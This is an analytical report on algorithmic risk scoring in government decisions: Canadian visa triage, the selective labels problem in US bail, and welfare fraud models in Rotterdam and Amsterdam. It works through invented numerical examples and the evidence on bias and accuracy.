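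The department reports that the system makes the assessment of routine files 87 percent faster. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), a briefing for parliamentary hearings, specifies that this refers to the eligibility assessment, not the whole application. The figure is also ambiguous. If an assessment used to take ten minutes, "87 percent faster" could mean that it now takes 1.3 minutes (87 percent less time) or 5.3 minutes (87 percent more files per hour). An applicant's total wait also depends on the queue and the admissibility check. IRCC's *How we use advanced analytics, automation and other technologies* claims that processing times would rise without these tools. That is plausible, but the 87 percent figure doesn't measure how much they would rise.

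### Objections from lawyers and researchers

Several witnesses warned the parliamentary committee that a model trained on past decisions could repeat past discrimination. One of them, Gideon Christian, argued that such a model would also make the bias harder to identify. Bellissimo cites a 2021 report on focus groups with the department's employees, which recorded that staff referred to certain African countries as "the dirty 30". This remark doesn't prove that officers decided visitor visas unfairly. If they did, the concern applies most directly to the 2022 model, because the original models were built on applications from China and India.

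New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* notes that no independent review has examined whether the triage produces uneven outcomes. The National Research Council called the method "excellent", but Nalbandian points out that the council is itself a government body. Its review dates from 2018, and IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) acknowledges that the review doesn't cover everything in the later federal directive on automated decisions.

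Lawyers also doubt that officers judge the remaining files independently. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, an immigration lawyer, told New Canadian Media that internal figures suggest officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary resident application. She argues that officers look for reasons to refuse a file once a system has flagged it as high-risk. The department says that its tools never recommend refusal and that officers don't see the triage rules or the model's analysis. But an officer who has to assess eligibility can still infer that the model probably didn't approve the file. The department seems aware of this, since it trains officers not to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a reason to refuse. It has not published evidence on whether the training works.

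Applicants have little chance of finding out how their own files were handled. Yameena Ansari, another lawyer, says they have no formal way to challenge their triage category, and that the records they can request contain no simple note of whether automated triage played a role. They can ask the Federal Court to review a refusal, but the court held in *Luk v. Canada* (2024) that using algorithms to process applications isn't in itself unfair.

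To study this problem from the applicants' side, Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about Canadian immigration and used software to group them by topic. Three of the 42 groups, with about 5 percent of the posts, dealt directly with visitor visas. In one of these posts, a traveller wrote that an officer had refused a friend a transit visa for insufficient funds, although the friend had reported having 1,500 Canadian dollars for a four-hour stopover. The traveller asked other users whether that was really not enough.

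The researchers conclude that the official documents make the system understandable to auditors but not to applicants, who try to work out the criteria from each other's results. They also find that applicants suspect their nationality or travel history affects their treatment, and that delays disrupt weddings, jobs and care for relatives in ways that a "moderate" impact rating doesn't reflect. The applicants' posts are good evidence of how confusing the process is, but weak evidence about the model. They come from a small, self-selected group of people who don't know which tier they were in, and officers made all the refusals they describe.

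Their point about speed is harder to dismiss. Automatic approval helps people whose files are already simple. It helps people with complicated files only if officers use the time saved to process those files sooner or more carefully. The department says this is the system's purpose, but the 87 percent figure covers only routine files.

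## What if the decision hides the outcome the model needs?

An agency that distrusts its officials' decisions as labels can train a model on what happened afterwards instead. But the decision often determines whether anyone learns the outcome. Canada learns whether visitors leave on time only if an officer lets them in, and a bank learns whether applicants repay a loan only if it lends them the money. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because outcomes are recorded only for cases decided one way.

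US bail decisions are the standard example. Shortly after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. If the judge releases him, the court later sees whether he turns up for his hearings. If the judge detains him, he can't miss a hearing, so nobody learns whether he would have turned up had he been released.

### What released defendants can't show

X is a defendant's recorded features, such as age, current charge and past missed court dates. Z is information the judge sees but the model isn't given, such as the defendant's behaviour in the courtroom. D is the decision, 1 for release and 0 for detention. Y is what would happen if the defendant were released, 1 for failing to appear in court and 0 for appearing.

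The court needs P(Y = 1 | X), the probability that a defendant with these features would fail to appear. Its records contain Y only where D = 1, so a model trained on them learns P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1). As De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) explain in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, such a model estimates risk only for the defendants a judge released.

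In an invented example, 1,000 defendants have identical features, but the judge can tell from another variable, Z, that half of them are much riskier than the rest.

| Risk of failing to appear | Defendants | Released | Failures among the released | Detained | Failures if the judge had released them too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 percent | 500 | 450 | 45 | 50 | 5 |
| 50 percent | 500 | 50 | 25 | 450 | 225 |
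| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 70 | 500 | 230 |

Of the 500 released defendants, 70 fail to appear, so the model gives everyone with these features a score of 0.14. The true rate among all 1,000 defendants is 0.30. If the court trusted the model and released all 1,000, it would expect 140 failures and get 300. The judge's skill causes the error, because if she had released 500 people by tossing a coin, about 30 percent would have failed to appear and the model would have learned the correct rate.

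More cases from the same judge wouldn't fix this problem, and the usual test on held-out data wouldn't reveal it. The developer can only test the model on other released defendants, about 14 percent of whom also fail to appear, so the model looks accurate. Lenders have the same problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which tests on approved applicants gave misleading results about how accurate and fair credit models were for all applicants.

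Selective labels can also reverse a judge's bias. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) models a decision-maker who discriminates against one group and has information that is missing from the training data. Suppose a second group of 1,000 defendants has the same risks as the first, but the judge is harsher toward them and releases 450 of the safer half and nobody from the riskier half. The observed failure rate among those released is 10 percent, so a model trained on outcomes rates this group as safer than the first. A model trained to copy her decisions would rate it as riskier.

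Some defendants have no outcomes on record. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that most statistical corrections for unrepresentative data require every kind of case to have some chance of being in the data, a condition called positivity. When that condition isn't met, the model still produces a score, but only by extrapolating from other kinds of defendants.

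### Putting limits on the unseen outcomes

The overall failure rate is an average of two rates, weighted by the shares of released and detained defendants:

P(Y = 1 | X) = P(D = 1 | X) × P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1) + P(D = 0 | X) × P(Y = 1 | X, D = 0)

In the example, the overall rate is 0.5 × 14 percent plus 0.5 × the unknown rate among the detained. It is 7 percent if none of the detained defendants would have failed to appear, and 57 percent if all of them would have. Without further assumptions, the data are consistent with any rate in between.

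A developer can narrow the range by assuming a limit on how much the detained differ from the released. In *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) turn such an assumption into upper and lower limits on each prediction and on measures such as the false positive rate. Suppose the court assumes that the detained would fail at a rate 0 to 40 percentage points higher than the released. The overall rate then lies between 14 and 34 percent, which includes the true 30. If the court instead assumes a difference of at most 25 points, the range shrinks to between 14 and 26.5 percent, which excludes the true rate, and the court could not detect the mistake from its records.

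The limits can come from a related outcome that is visible for everyone, such as whether a rejected loan applicant defaulted on other debts. Rambachan and colleagues applied their method to personal loan applications at a large Australian bank. Changing the assumptions substantially changed which applicants counted as low-risk. An analysis that ignored hidden information suggested that an existing credit score was more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. The researchers calculated how large the hidden differences would have to be for this gap to disappear, so readers can decide whether differences of that size are plausible. I find this more useful than a single corrected figure.

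Missing outcomes also limit fairness checks. As *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes, an agency can always compare groups' acceptance rates because it knows all its own decisions. Comparing how it treats people who would have repaid a loan requires the missing repayment outcomes. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), which studies the trade-off between fairness and accuracy, gets a single answer only by assuming that judges had no relevant information beyond the recorded features and that every kind of defendant had some chance of release. If judges knew more, it gives a range of possible answers.

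### Using the differences between judges

Comparing strict and lenient judges can narrow the range without guessing what detained defendants would have done if released. A defendant detained by one judge might have been released by another, and where courts assign cases more or less at random, each judge sees a similar mix of people. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) treats the assigned judge as an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects whether the outcome is observed but not the outcome itself.

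This requires three things. Judges must release different shares of similar defendants. The assignment of defendants to judges must be unrelated to Z and Y, given the recorded features. The judge must affect the recorded outcome only through the decision to release. The last condition can fail if judges set different bail amounts, since a defendant with more money at stake has a stronger reason to return to court.

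Suppose a more lenient judge sees another 1,000 defendants with the same mix of risks. She releases all 500 of the safer ones and 300 of the riskier ones, and 200 of these 800 people fail to appear. The overall rate is 20 percent if none of the 200 detained defendants would have failed to appear, and 40 percent if all of them would have. The first judge's cases allowed anything from 7 to 57 percent. Since both judges see the same mix, the true rate must fall within both ranges, so it lies between 20 and 40 percent.

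To get a single number, Chen and colleagues must also assume that the differences between judges are unrelated to the hidden part of the risk. With two judges, their formula divides the difference in failures by the difference in releases. In this example, that gives (200 − 70) / (800 − 500), or 43 percent, well above the true 30 percent. The result is too high because it is the failure rate among the additional people the lenient judge released, most of whom came from the riskier half. It would have been 30 percent if she had released equally many additional people from each half. Chen and colleagues consider the assumption too strong for many real settings.

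They tested both approaches on 10,459 approved home loan applications with known repayment outcomes. They randomly assigned the applications to ten simulated loan officers and hid the outcome whenever an officer refused a loan. The new methods' advantage over a model trained only on the visible outcomes grew as the officers' decisions depended more on hidden information. The method based on ranges did better than the exact formula even when the formula's additional assumption held, perhaps because the formula involves a ratio that is hard to estimate. Since the officers were simulated, the test can't show whether real officers meet the conditions.

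Extrapolation can also give a single number. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, use differences between judges to estimate what would happen if a judge released everyone. In the example, failures rise from 7 percent of all defendants at a release rate of 50 percent to 20 percent at a release rate of 80 percent. A straight line through these points reaches about 29 percent at a release rate of 100 percent. This is close to the true figure, but a court where no judge releases nearly everyone has to guess the shape of the line at that end.

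*Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) calculates limits instead, using bail data from New York City. The paper shows that the failure rate under universal release is also needed to measure whether judges treat racial groups differently. A judge's release rate among people who would misbehave is the recorded number who misbehaved after release, divided by the unrecorded number who would have misbehaved if everyone had been released.

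### Treating unanimous decisions as labels

Differences between officials don't help with cases they all decide the same way. For these cases, De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using the decision itself as the label. They tested this on Allegheny County's child maltreatment hotline, again with placement in foster care within two years as the outcome. This outcome was available only for reports that call workers chose to investigate.

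The researchers first trained a model to predict the call workers' decisions, which are on record for every report. If the model gave a report less than a 5 percent chance of being investigated, they added the report to the training data with the label "no placement". They could then give more weight to investigated reports of a kind that workers seldom investigate. For example, an investigated report that had a 20 percent chance of being investigated counts five times, to stand in for the four similar reports without an outcome.

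The added labels hardly changed the model's measured accuracy on the county's real data, which covered 83,311 referrals. A model trained only on investigated reports already gave low scores to the reports that workers almost always screened out, and there were few of these. The researchers also built a partly simulated version of the data in which workers confidently and correctly screened out many reports. In that version, the model trained only on investigated reports performed badly on the screened-out ones, and adding the labels largely solved the problem.

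The method assumes that officials are right when they agree. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest defendants who are ineligible for bail as a possible example, but this seems a poor one. Judges detain them because the law requires it, so their detention is little evidence of whether a particular defendant would return to court. The method also doesn't help with the 1,000 defendants in the table, because the judge released half of them. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) reports that a later version beat the alternatives in simulations with selective labels, except in the method's known failure mode.

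### Contraction and the New York bail study

A court that only wants to compare an algorithm's decisions with its judges' decisions may not need to know each defendant's risk. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, introduced a method for this called contraction. It starts with the people a lenient judge released, whose outcomes are all known. The algorithm then selects the riskiest of them to detain until the release rate matches a stricter judge's.

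Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants, and 120 fail to appear. A strict judge releases 800 of a similar 1,000, and 100 fail to appear. The algorithm picks 100 of the lenient judge's 900 to detain. If 40 of those 100 were among the 120 who failed to appear, 80 failures remain, 20 fewer than under the strict judge at the same release rate. The outcomes for the algorithm's 800 are known because the lenient judge released all of them. This method, called contraction, can't test an algorithm that releases more people than the most lenient judge does, because the outcomes for the additional people are unknown. It also needs judges to receive comparable cases.

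*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) applied this approach to arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges made a release decision in 758,027 of these cases, and 554,689 remained after the researchers set some aside for a final test. Judges released 73.6 percent of defendants, and 15.2 percent of those released failed to appear. New York law required judges to consider only the risk of failure to appear, so the researchers trained their model to predict it. The model combined many small decision trees and used the defendant's current charge, criminal record and age, but not race.

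The study's simplest finding needs no correction for selective labels. For the 1 percent of defendants it rated riskiest, the model predicted an average 62.6 percent chance of failing to appear, yet judges released almost half of them. Of those released, 56.3 percent failed to appear. Judges may have misjudged the risk, or they may have known it and been very reluctant to jail anyone.

Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges who worked in the same courthouse in the same month and on the same day of the week, where the mix of cases didn't seem to depend on the judge. They divided the judges into five groups by leniency. The most lenient group released 82.9 percent of defendants, and the next group's release rate was 6.6 percentage points lower. If the stricter judges had ranked defendants as the model did, all of their additional detentions would have come from the riskiest 12 percent of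 defendants, but only a third did.

The judges' additional detentions reduced failures to appear by 9.9 percent. If the algorithm had chosen the same number of additional people to detain, the reduction would have been 20.1 percent. It could have matched the judges' reduction by raising the detention rate by 2.8 percentage points instead of 6.6.

The study's best-known figures come from another simulation, in which the algorithm decides every case. At the judges' release rate, it would reduce failures to appear by 24.7 percent. Or it could keep failures constant and cut the share of defendants in jail from 26.4 to 15.4 percent, a reduction of about 42 percent. This simulation releases people whom judges detained, and the researchers filled in their outcomes with those of released defendants with similar features. In the invented example, this method would assign the detained defendants a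 failure rate of 14 percent, when their true rate is 46 percent.

### Objections to the study

Judges may have had good reasons for detaining people who look low-risk in the data. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a gang tattoo that a judge can see and the model can't. They reply that most of the simulated gain comes from jailing high-risk people whom judges released, and whose outcomes are therefore known. They also tested the extreme assumption that everyone the most lenient judges detained would have failed to appear. The algorithm still achieved 58 percent of the original reduction in failures, or 44 percent of the original reduction in jailing, which leaves reductions of roughly 14 and 19 percent.

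Contraction has a related weakness. The algorithm starts from the lenient judges' releases, so its results may partly reflect those judges' skill at reading defendants. If they were unusually skilled, the people they released should have been safer than people with the same features whom other judges released. The researchers trained a model on the lenient judges' releases and used it to predict outcomes for the other judges' releases. The predictions were about right on average, which suggests that the lenient judges were not unusually skilled.

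Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. Raising the detention rate by 6.6 percentage points reduced failures by 13.4 percent when this model chose whom to detain, and by 9.9 percent when the judges chose. Models of individual judges also outperformed the actual judges, so the gain didn't come only from averaging many people's opinions. Whatever made judges depart from their usual pattern seems to have been a distraction more often than useful information. These results support the argument that copying officials can remove some of their random errors, although the model trained on defendants' behaviour did better.

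Judges may also care about more than missed court dates. An algorithm could do better than judges on that measure but worse on violence or racial equality. Kleinberg and colleagues call this problem omitted payoff bias. In their simulation, the algorithm trained on failures to appear also reduced re-arrests by 11.1 percent and re-arrests for violent crimes by 15 percent. The share of Black and Hispanic people in jail would have risen slightly, from 88.9 to 90.1 percent, but the researchers could prevent any increase while keeping almost all of the other gains.

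These replies cover only what the data measure. The researchers had no data on employment or family, so if a judge releases a high-risk defendant because he has children at home or would otherwise lose his job, they count her decision as a mistake. As indirect evidence, they cite a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia, in which judges who received risk-based guidelines changed their decisions. They argue that judges who were already satisfied with their decisions would have ignored the guidelines, but the judges may have deferred to them anyway.

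The researchers acknowledge that the simulated gains also assume judges follow every recommendation. They found similar patterns among 151,461 felony defendants in 40 large US counties, where the algorithm could reduce crime by 18.8 percent at the same release rate. But those data don't identify the judges, so the researchers couldn't repeat the comparison between strict and lenient judges.

Later research on New York supports a more cautious claim. Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20 percent of the city's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. The true share could be much higher, but the estimate doesn't establish that most judges predict misconduct poorly.

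### Recovering what the judge saw

Language models offer a new way to address the problem, by turning part of Z into data. One method in *Triage Score* (2026) uses a language model to extract a numerical summary from the text of an affidavit in each defendant's case. The method assumes that the text contains a small number of features which, together with the recorded data, account for everything that links the judge's decision to the outcome. This is more plausible than assuming that the charge and criminal record are enough. But an affidavit won't show how a defendant behaved in the courtroom, and the problem remains if that behavior influenced the judge and predicts the outcome.

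*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that every method of filling in the missing labels depends on assumptions that nobody can verify. Earlier research on legal appeals, which the paper cites, found that the choice of method can change a model's behaviour substantially. A developer who tries several methods can at least see which predictions depend on that choice. Checking the assumptions would require new outcomes, for instance from cases decided at random, but deciding at random is hard to justify when the decision is whether to jail someone.

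The problem can get worse when the model makes the decisions. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which a model accepts only one type of applicant, and all of them turn out well. Retraining on these outcomes pushes the model towards the most extreme version of the same rule, and it never receives evidence about anyone else. In a court with many judges, the lenient ones release some defendants whom stricter colleagues would detain, and those releases show how such defendants behave. If a single model with a fixed threshold replaced all the judges, that evidence would disappear.

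## What do records of past fraud investigations teach a model?

A benefits office usually finds out whether a claimant broke the rules only if someone investigates, so it has a selective labels problem much like the one in bail courts. Every fraud label depends on officials' decisions about whom to investigate and whether the findings count as fraud.

### Whom to check and what to call it

Suppose Marta's city pays benefits to 1,000 people in each of two districts, North and South, and 100 people in each district have an error in their file. Investigators check 400 people in North and 100 in South. What a model learns depends on how the investigators chose whom to check and how the developer treats the people who weren't checked.

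| Training data | Label "fraud" in North | Label "fraud" in South |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investigated people only, picked at random | 40 of 400 (10 percent) | 10 of 100 (10 percent) |
| Everyone, with uninvestigated people labelled "no fraud" | 40 of 1,000 (4 percent) | 10 of 1,000 (1 percent) |
| Investigated people only, picked at random in North and after tips in South | 40 of 400 (10 percent) | 50 of 100 (50 percent) |

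Suppose 10% of residents make errors in each of two areas, North and South, but investigators check people in North four times as often. If they choose people at random and the developer leaves out everyone they didn't check, the extra checks don't make North look riskier. But if the developer counts unchecked people as honest, North looks four times as risky as South. If investigators instead follow 100 tips in South, half of them right, and still check North at random, South looks five times as risky as North among the people checked.

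Records may also label honest mistakes as fraud. Suppose Marta earns 150 euros from a weekend job and forgets to report it. If the database allows only "fraud" and "no fraud", her mistake may get the same label as a forged payslip. A model trained on such labels partly predicts who makes honest mistakes, and these may be people with irregular incomes or trouble reading official letters.

### Rotterdam's mixed training cases

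Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, found both problems in a model that Rotterdam used from 2017 to 2021 to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by fraud risk. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people in an average year. The model combined 500 small decision trees and used 315 inputs, including caseworkers' comments on people's appearance.

Rotterdam labelled both deliberate and unintended violations as fraud. The training cases came from random samples, anonymous tips, the model's earlier selections and "theme investigations", which could target a group such as all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. About half of the people in the training data had the fraud label, compared with about 21 percent of recipients the city had picked at random.

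The training data also included only 52 people under 27, whereas a representative dataset of the same size would have had about 880. Yet age influenced the score far more than any other input, and younger people scored higher. The model therefore learned about the youngest recipients from very few people, and the reporters couldn't tell how investigators had selected those people.

To isolate the effect of a characteristic, the reporters made two copies of the training data, changed that characteristic for everyone and compared the scores. People were about 2.2 times as likely to land in the highest-risk group when their Dutch was listed as poor rather than good, and 1.25 times as likely when they were listed as women rather than men. The mixed label may explain part of the language effect, since someone who can't read a letter about reporting duties can easily break one by accident. But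 Rotterdam withheld the labels, so the reporters couldn't test this explanation or check whether the high-scoring groups broke the rules more often. Labels from the random samples would have been the best evidence, which is one argument for random control samples.

The model's accuracy was also poor, only 50 percent better than random selection in Rotterdam's own evaluation. If this refers to the share of investigations that find a violation, the model would raise that share from 21 to about 32 percent. The Rotterdam Court of Audit, the city's public auditor, named fluency in Dutch as an input that could lead to unwanted discrimination. The city told the reporters that it had changed the model's inputs four times before withdrawing it, and that its own tests had also found bias.

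### What the childcare benefits scandal establishes

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is harder to attribute to training data. Over six years, authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or migrants' children, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The national benefits service used a risk model to pick applications for manual checks. Çapkurt (2025), in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG*, describes this model as self-learning, meaning it used machine learning to find statistical links between risk indicators.

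The model singled out vulnerable people. Those it rated as risky disproportionately lacked Dutch nationality, had family incomes below 20,000 euros, lived without a partner and had several children in care. The tax authority also used the scores to train other models until 2019.

What the model learned from officials' past decisions is much less clear. Çapkurt does not identify the cases used to train it. The pattern in its scores could reflect whom officials had investigated before, who had made mistakes on their forms, or the use of nationality as an indicator. Lighthouse Reports also considers it unclear how large a role the model played in the scandal.

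Much of the harm came after parents had been selected. Officials demanded annual statements, records of childcare hours and proof of payment, sometimes for several years. The service reclaimed large sums under an interpretation of the law that the government later acknowledged was too strict. It denied payment plans to parents whom it accused of intent or gross negligence. Parents chosen at random would have faced the same law and the same collectors, so a perfectly fair model would have spread this harm more evenly but not made it less severe.

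The model may still have made the checks themselves harsher. Officials who handled high-scoring applications knew that these applications were considered high-risk, but not why. Some told the accounting firm PwC that they may have searched extra carefully for evidence to confirm the score. PwC could not reconstruct how the scores had affected individual parents.

### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

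Amsterdam started designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019 and tried to avoid such failures. A caseworker checks each welfare application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may request bank statements, call in the applicant for a meeting or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city.

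Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted it to flag fewer applicants than caseworkers did, find errors in a larger share of the applications it flagged, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. Officials projected that it would save 2.4 million euros a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

The model was trained on about 3,400 past investigations, each labelled "investigation-worthy" or "not investigation-worthy". The city admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation. Lighthouse Reports found that more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy". This is hard to reconcile with Bodaar's figure, unless the label covers more than wrongdoing or the training cases differed from ordinary applications. The data did not include applications that never led to an investigation.

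Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that learns a separate contribution for each feature and adds them up to get a score. For example, an official can see how much an applicant's number of registered addresses raised the score. But this doesn't show whether past officials were right about people with many addresses.

The final version used 15 features, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses. It left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. An earlier version had used age, but the city removed it after objections from the Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates. The council still called for an end to the project in March 2022. It argued that only around 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, so processing every applicant's data in this way was disproportionate.

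### Bias tests and reweighting

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants, to find out which flags were wrong. The model was 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. It wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one.

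These comparisons use the measure of fairness that the city had chosen, the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by everyone in that group. Officials reasoned that an unjustified investigation is a burden, and that every group should carry an equal share of it. Lighthouse Reports calculated other measures for the original model as well:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
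| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6 percent | 53.0 percent |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group (the city's measure) | 13.7 percent | 17.7 percent |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people not worth investigating | 25.9 percent | 43.9 percent |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6 percent | 33.3 percent |

Flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong, but non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate were more likely to be flagged. Both can be true because officials considered a larger share of the non-Dutch applicants worth investigating. The percentages imply about 60 percent, compared with 47 percent of the Dutch applicants.

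Even if the two groups were equal on the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants would still be at a disadvantage. If the model wrongly flagged 13.7 percent of all applicants in each group, it would flag 26 percent of the Dutch applicants who were not worth investigating and 34 percent of the non-Dutch ones. These comparisons, like any fairness check, depend on the labels being correct.

To reduce the bias, the city reweighted the training data, which means that some cases counted for more than others when the model learned. In an invented example, officials have investigated 500 people with a Western nationality and 500 with a non-Western one. They labelled 200 of the Western group and 300 of the non-Western group as investigation-worthy. The developer can give these cases the following weights:

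| Group | Label | Cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Western | Worthy | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |
| Western | Not worthy | 300 | 0.83 | 250 |
| Non-Western | Worthy | 300 | 0.83 | 250 |
| Non-Western | Not worthy | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |

Half of each group now counts as investigation-worthy, so the model is less likely to score features common among non-Western applicants as risky. Amsterdam adjusted its weights in the same directions. But the method doesn't correct any labels. If officials wrongly labelled 100 non-Western applicants, those errors stay in the data with a lower weight, and the correct labels in the same row lose weight too. If the groups really did differ, the weights would hide that difference. The developer can't tell from the investigation records whether the labels were wrong or the groups differed.

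On the test data, reweighting made Dutch and non-Dutch applicants about equally likely to be wrongly flagged, as the city wanted. It did the same for applicants with Western and non-Western nationalities. Men were still at a disadvantage, however, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. The city had not tested for parenthood. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, also warned that a model could be fair to migrants on average and still treat migrant women unfairly. A 2020 study at the City of Amsterdam had already found that fairness formulas don't always deliver what they promise and that much depends on the quality of the initial data, according to *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, an article from the Dutch statistics office, CBS.

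### The live pilot

In 2023, the city piloted the reweighted model on real applications. Before it had the pilot's results, the city claimed in its public Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, that the model selected applications better than staff did and treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. Internal tests had shown the model to be 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers.

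The model scored 1,582 applications between April and August and flagged 408 of them, or 26 percent. Applicants could opt out, but nobody did. An official went through a six-question checklist for each flagged application and decided whether it needed an investigation. Unflagged applications went to the income-support staff, who could still refer them to investigators.

The direction of the bias changed between the test and the pilot:

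| Who selected the applications? | More likely to be wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- |
| Caseworkers, before the pilot | Women and Dutch nationals |
| Original model, in the test | Men, non-Dutch and non-Western nationals |
| Reweighted model, in the test | Men; little difference by nationality |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Women and Dutch nationals |

In the pilot, women were 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. This reversal is inconclusive because the numbers were small. If half of the 408 flags were wrong and equal numbers of men and women applied, about 112 women and 92 men would have been wrongly flagged. The 95 percent confidence interval for women's likelihood of being wrongly flagged, relative to men's, would then run from 6 percent lower to 58 percent higher. Chance could explain the difference, but so could a real bias that reweighting had introduced or failed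 to remove.

The model also flagged too many people. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the model's threshold, a score of 0.56, was too low because investigation-worthy cases were much more common in the training data than among real applicants. Caseworkers had flagged only about 7 percent of the beneficiary population.

As a rough example, suppose that half of the training cases but only 7 percent of new applications are worth investigating. Among training cases with a score of 0.56, 56 are worth investigating for every 44 that aren't. Among new applications with the same score, the ratio is 56 × 7 to 44 × 93, or 392 to 4,092, so only about 9 percent are worth investigating. This assumes that applications worth investigating have the same mix of features in both sets, and that the others do too. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but it wouldn't necessarily have fixed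 the bias.

Sources disagree on whether the model outperformed the caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports found that it mostly increased the number of investigations and was hardly more likely than the old process to identify applications that deserved investigation. openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. Çapkurt, citing the city's evaluation, writes that the model selected applications more effectively.

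The disagreement may partly be about whether to count the share of flags that are wrong or the number. If 55 of caseworkers' 100 flags are wrong and 125 of a model's 250 are wrong, the share falls from 55 to 50 percent, but 70 more people face an unnecessary investigation. One of the pilot's official goals was to lower the proportion of false positives, which a city could do while wrongly investigating more people.

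The accounts also differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications independently. The Pulitzer Center article says that a human would review each application at the same time as the model. Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the old process, which left the city without a direct comparison. The register and Çapkurt describe officials checking applications after the model had flagged them, so Lighthouse Reports' account seems more likely. If so, the model could only be compared with caseworkers' results from an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different.

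### Were the caseworkers any fairer?

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, Amsterdam's alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not rule out discrimination. The city council supported his decision the following April. The city estimated it had spent about 500,000 euros on development, plus 35,000 euros on a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

Some people who had worked on Smart Check thought this was the wrong standard. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted to test it for about another year. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that the city was returning to a manual process that had its own biases. Çapkurt adds that nobody can exclude bias with certainty, so the question is how much of it is acceptable and how to minimise it.

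Stopping the model didn't make the selection fair, because the caseworkers were biased against women and Dutch nationals. If the city had judged them by the alderman's standard, it would have had to stop them too. It knew about their bias only because it had measured their decisions for comparison with the model, which agencies rarely do.

But the caseworkers' bias justifies using the model only if the model does better, and the pilot didn't show that it does. The model's errors disproportionately affected the same two groups as the caseworkers' errors. It also flagged about a quarter of all applicants, although the city had built it to reduce the number of investigations. Even the city's more favourable account of the model's accuracy includes no comparison with similar applications that caseworkers had screened alone. De Zwart had advised the city to stop because he thought the model's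 usefulness was too uncertain to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment.

On this evidence, ending live use was reasonable, more because of the extra investigations and the missing comparison than because of the reversed bias. De Koning's further year of testing could have been worthwhile if caseworkers had screened some of the applications without the model. Amsterdam has since promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by mid-2025 it had postponed publication several times.

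## Are decisions still independent once officials see the score?

In Amsterdam's pilot, an official who opened a flagged application knew that the model had picked it, so her decision to investigate could reflect the applicant, the flag or both. Whenever officials see a score before they decide, the score partly determines some of the labels their decisions create.

### Higher agreement without better decisions

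Suppose caseworkers in Marta's city decide 1,000 claims without seeing a score, and 800 of their decisions match the model's. The city then puts the score on their screens. The caseworkers now follow the model in half of all claims and decide the rest as before. Agreement is 100 percent in one half and 80 percent in the other, so the recorded agreement rate rises to 90 percent.

This doesn't mean the decisions have improved. Whether they have depends on the 200 claims on which the caseworkers and the model would have disagreed, because the caseworkers now defer to the model on 100 of them. The table assumes that both are right on 720 of the 800 claims on which they agree.

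| Who is right in the 200 disagreements? | Correct decisions without the score | Correct decisions with the score | Agreement rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caseworkers in 100, model in 100 | 820 | 820 | Rises from 80 to 90 percent |
| Caseworkers in 140, model in 60 | 860 | 820 | Rises from 80 to 90 percent |
| Caseworkers in 60, model in 140 | 780 | 820 | Rises from 80 to 90 percent |

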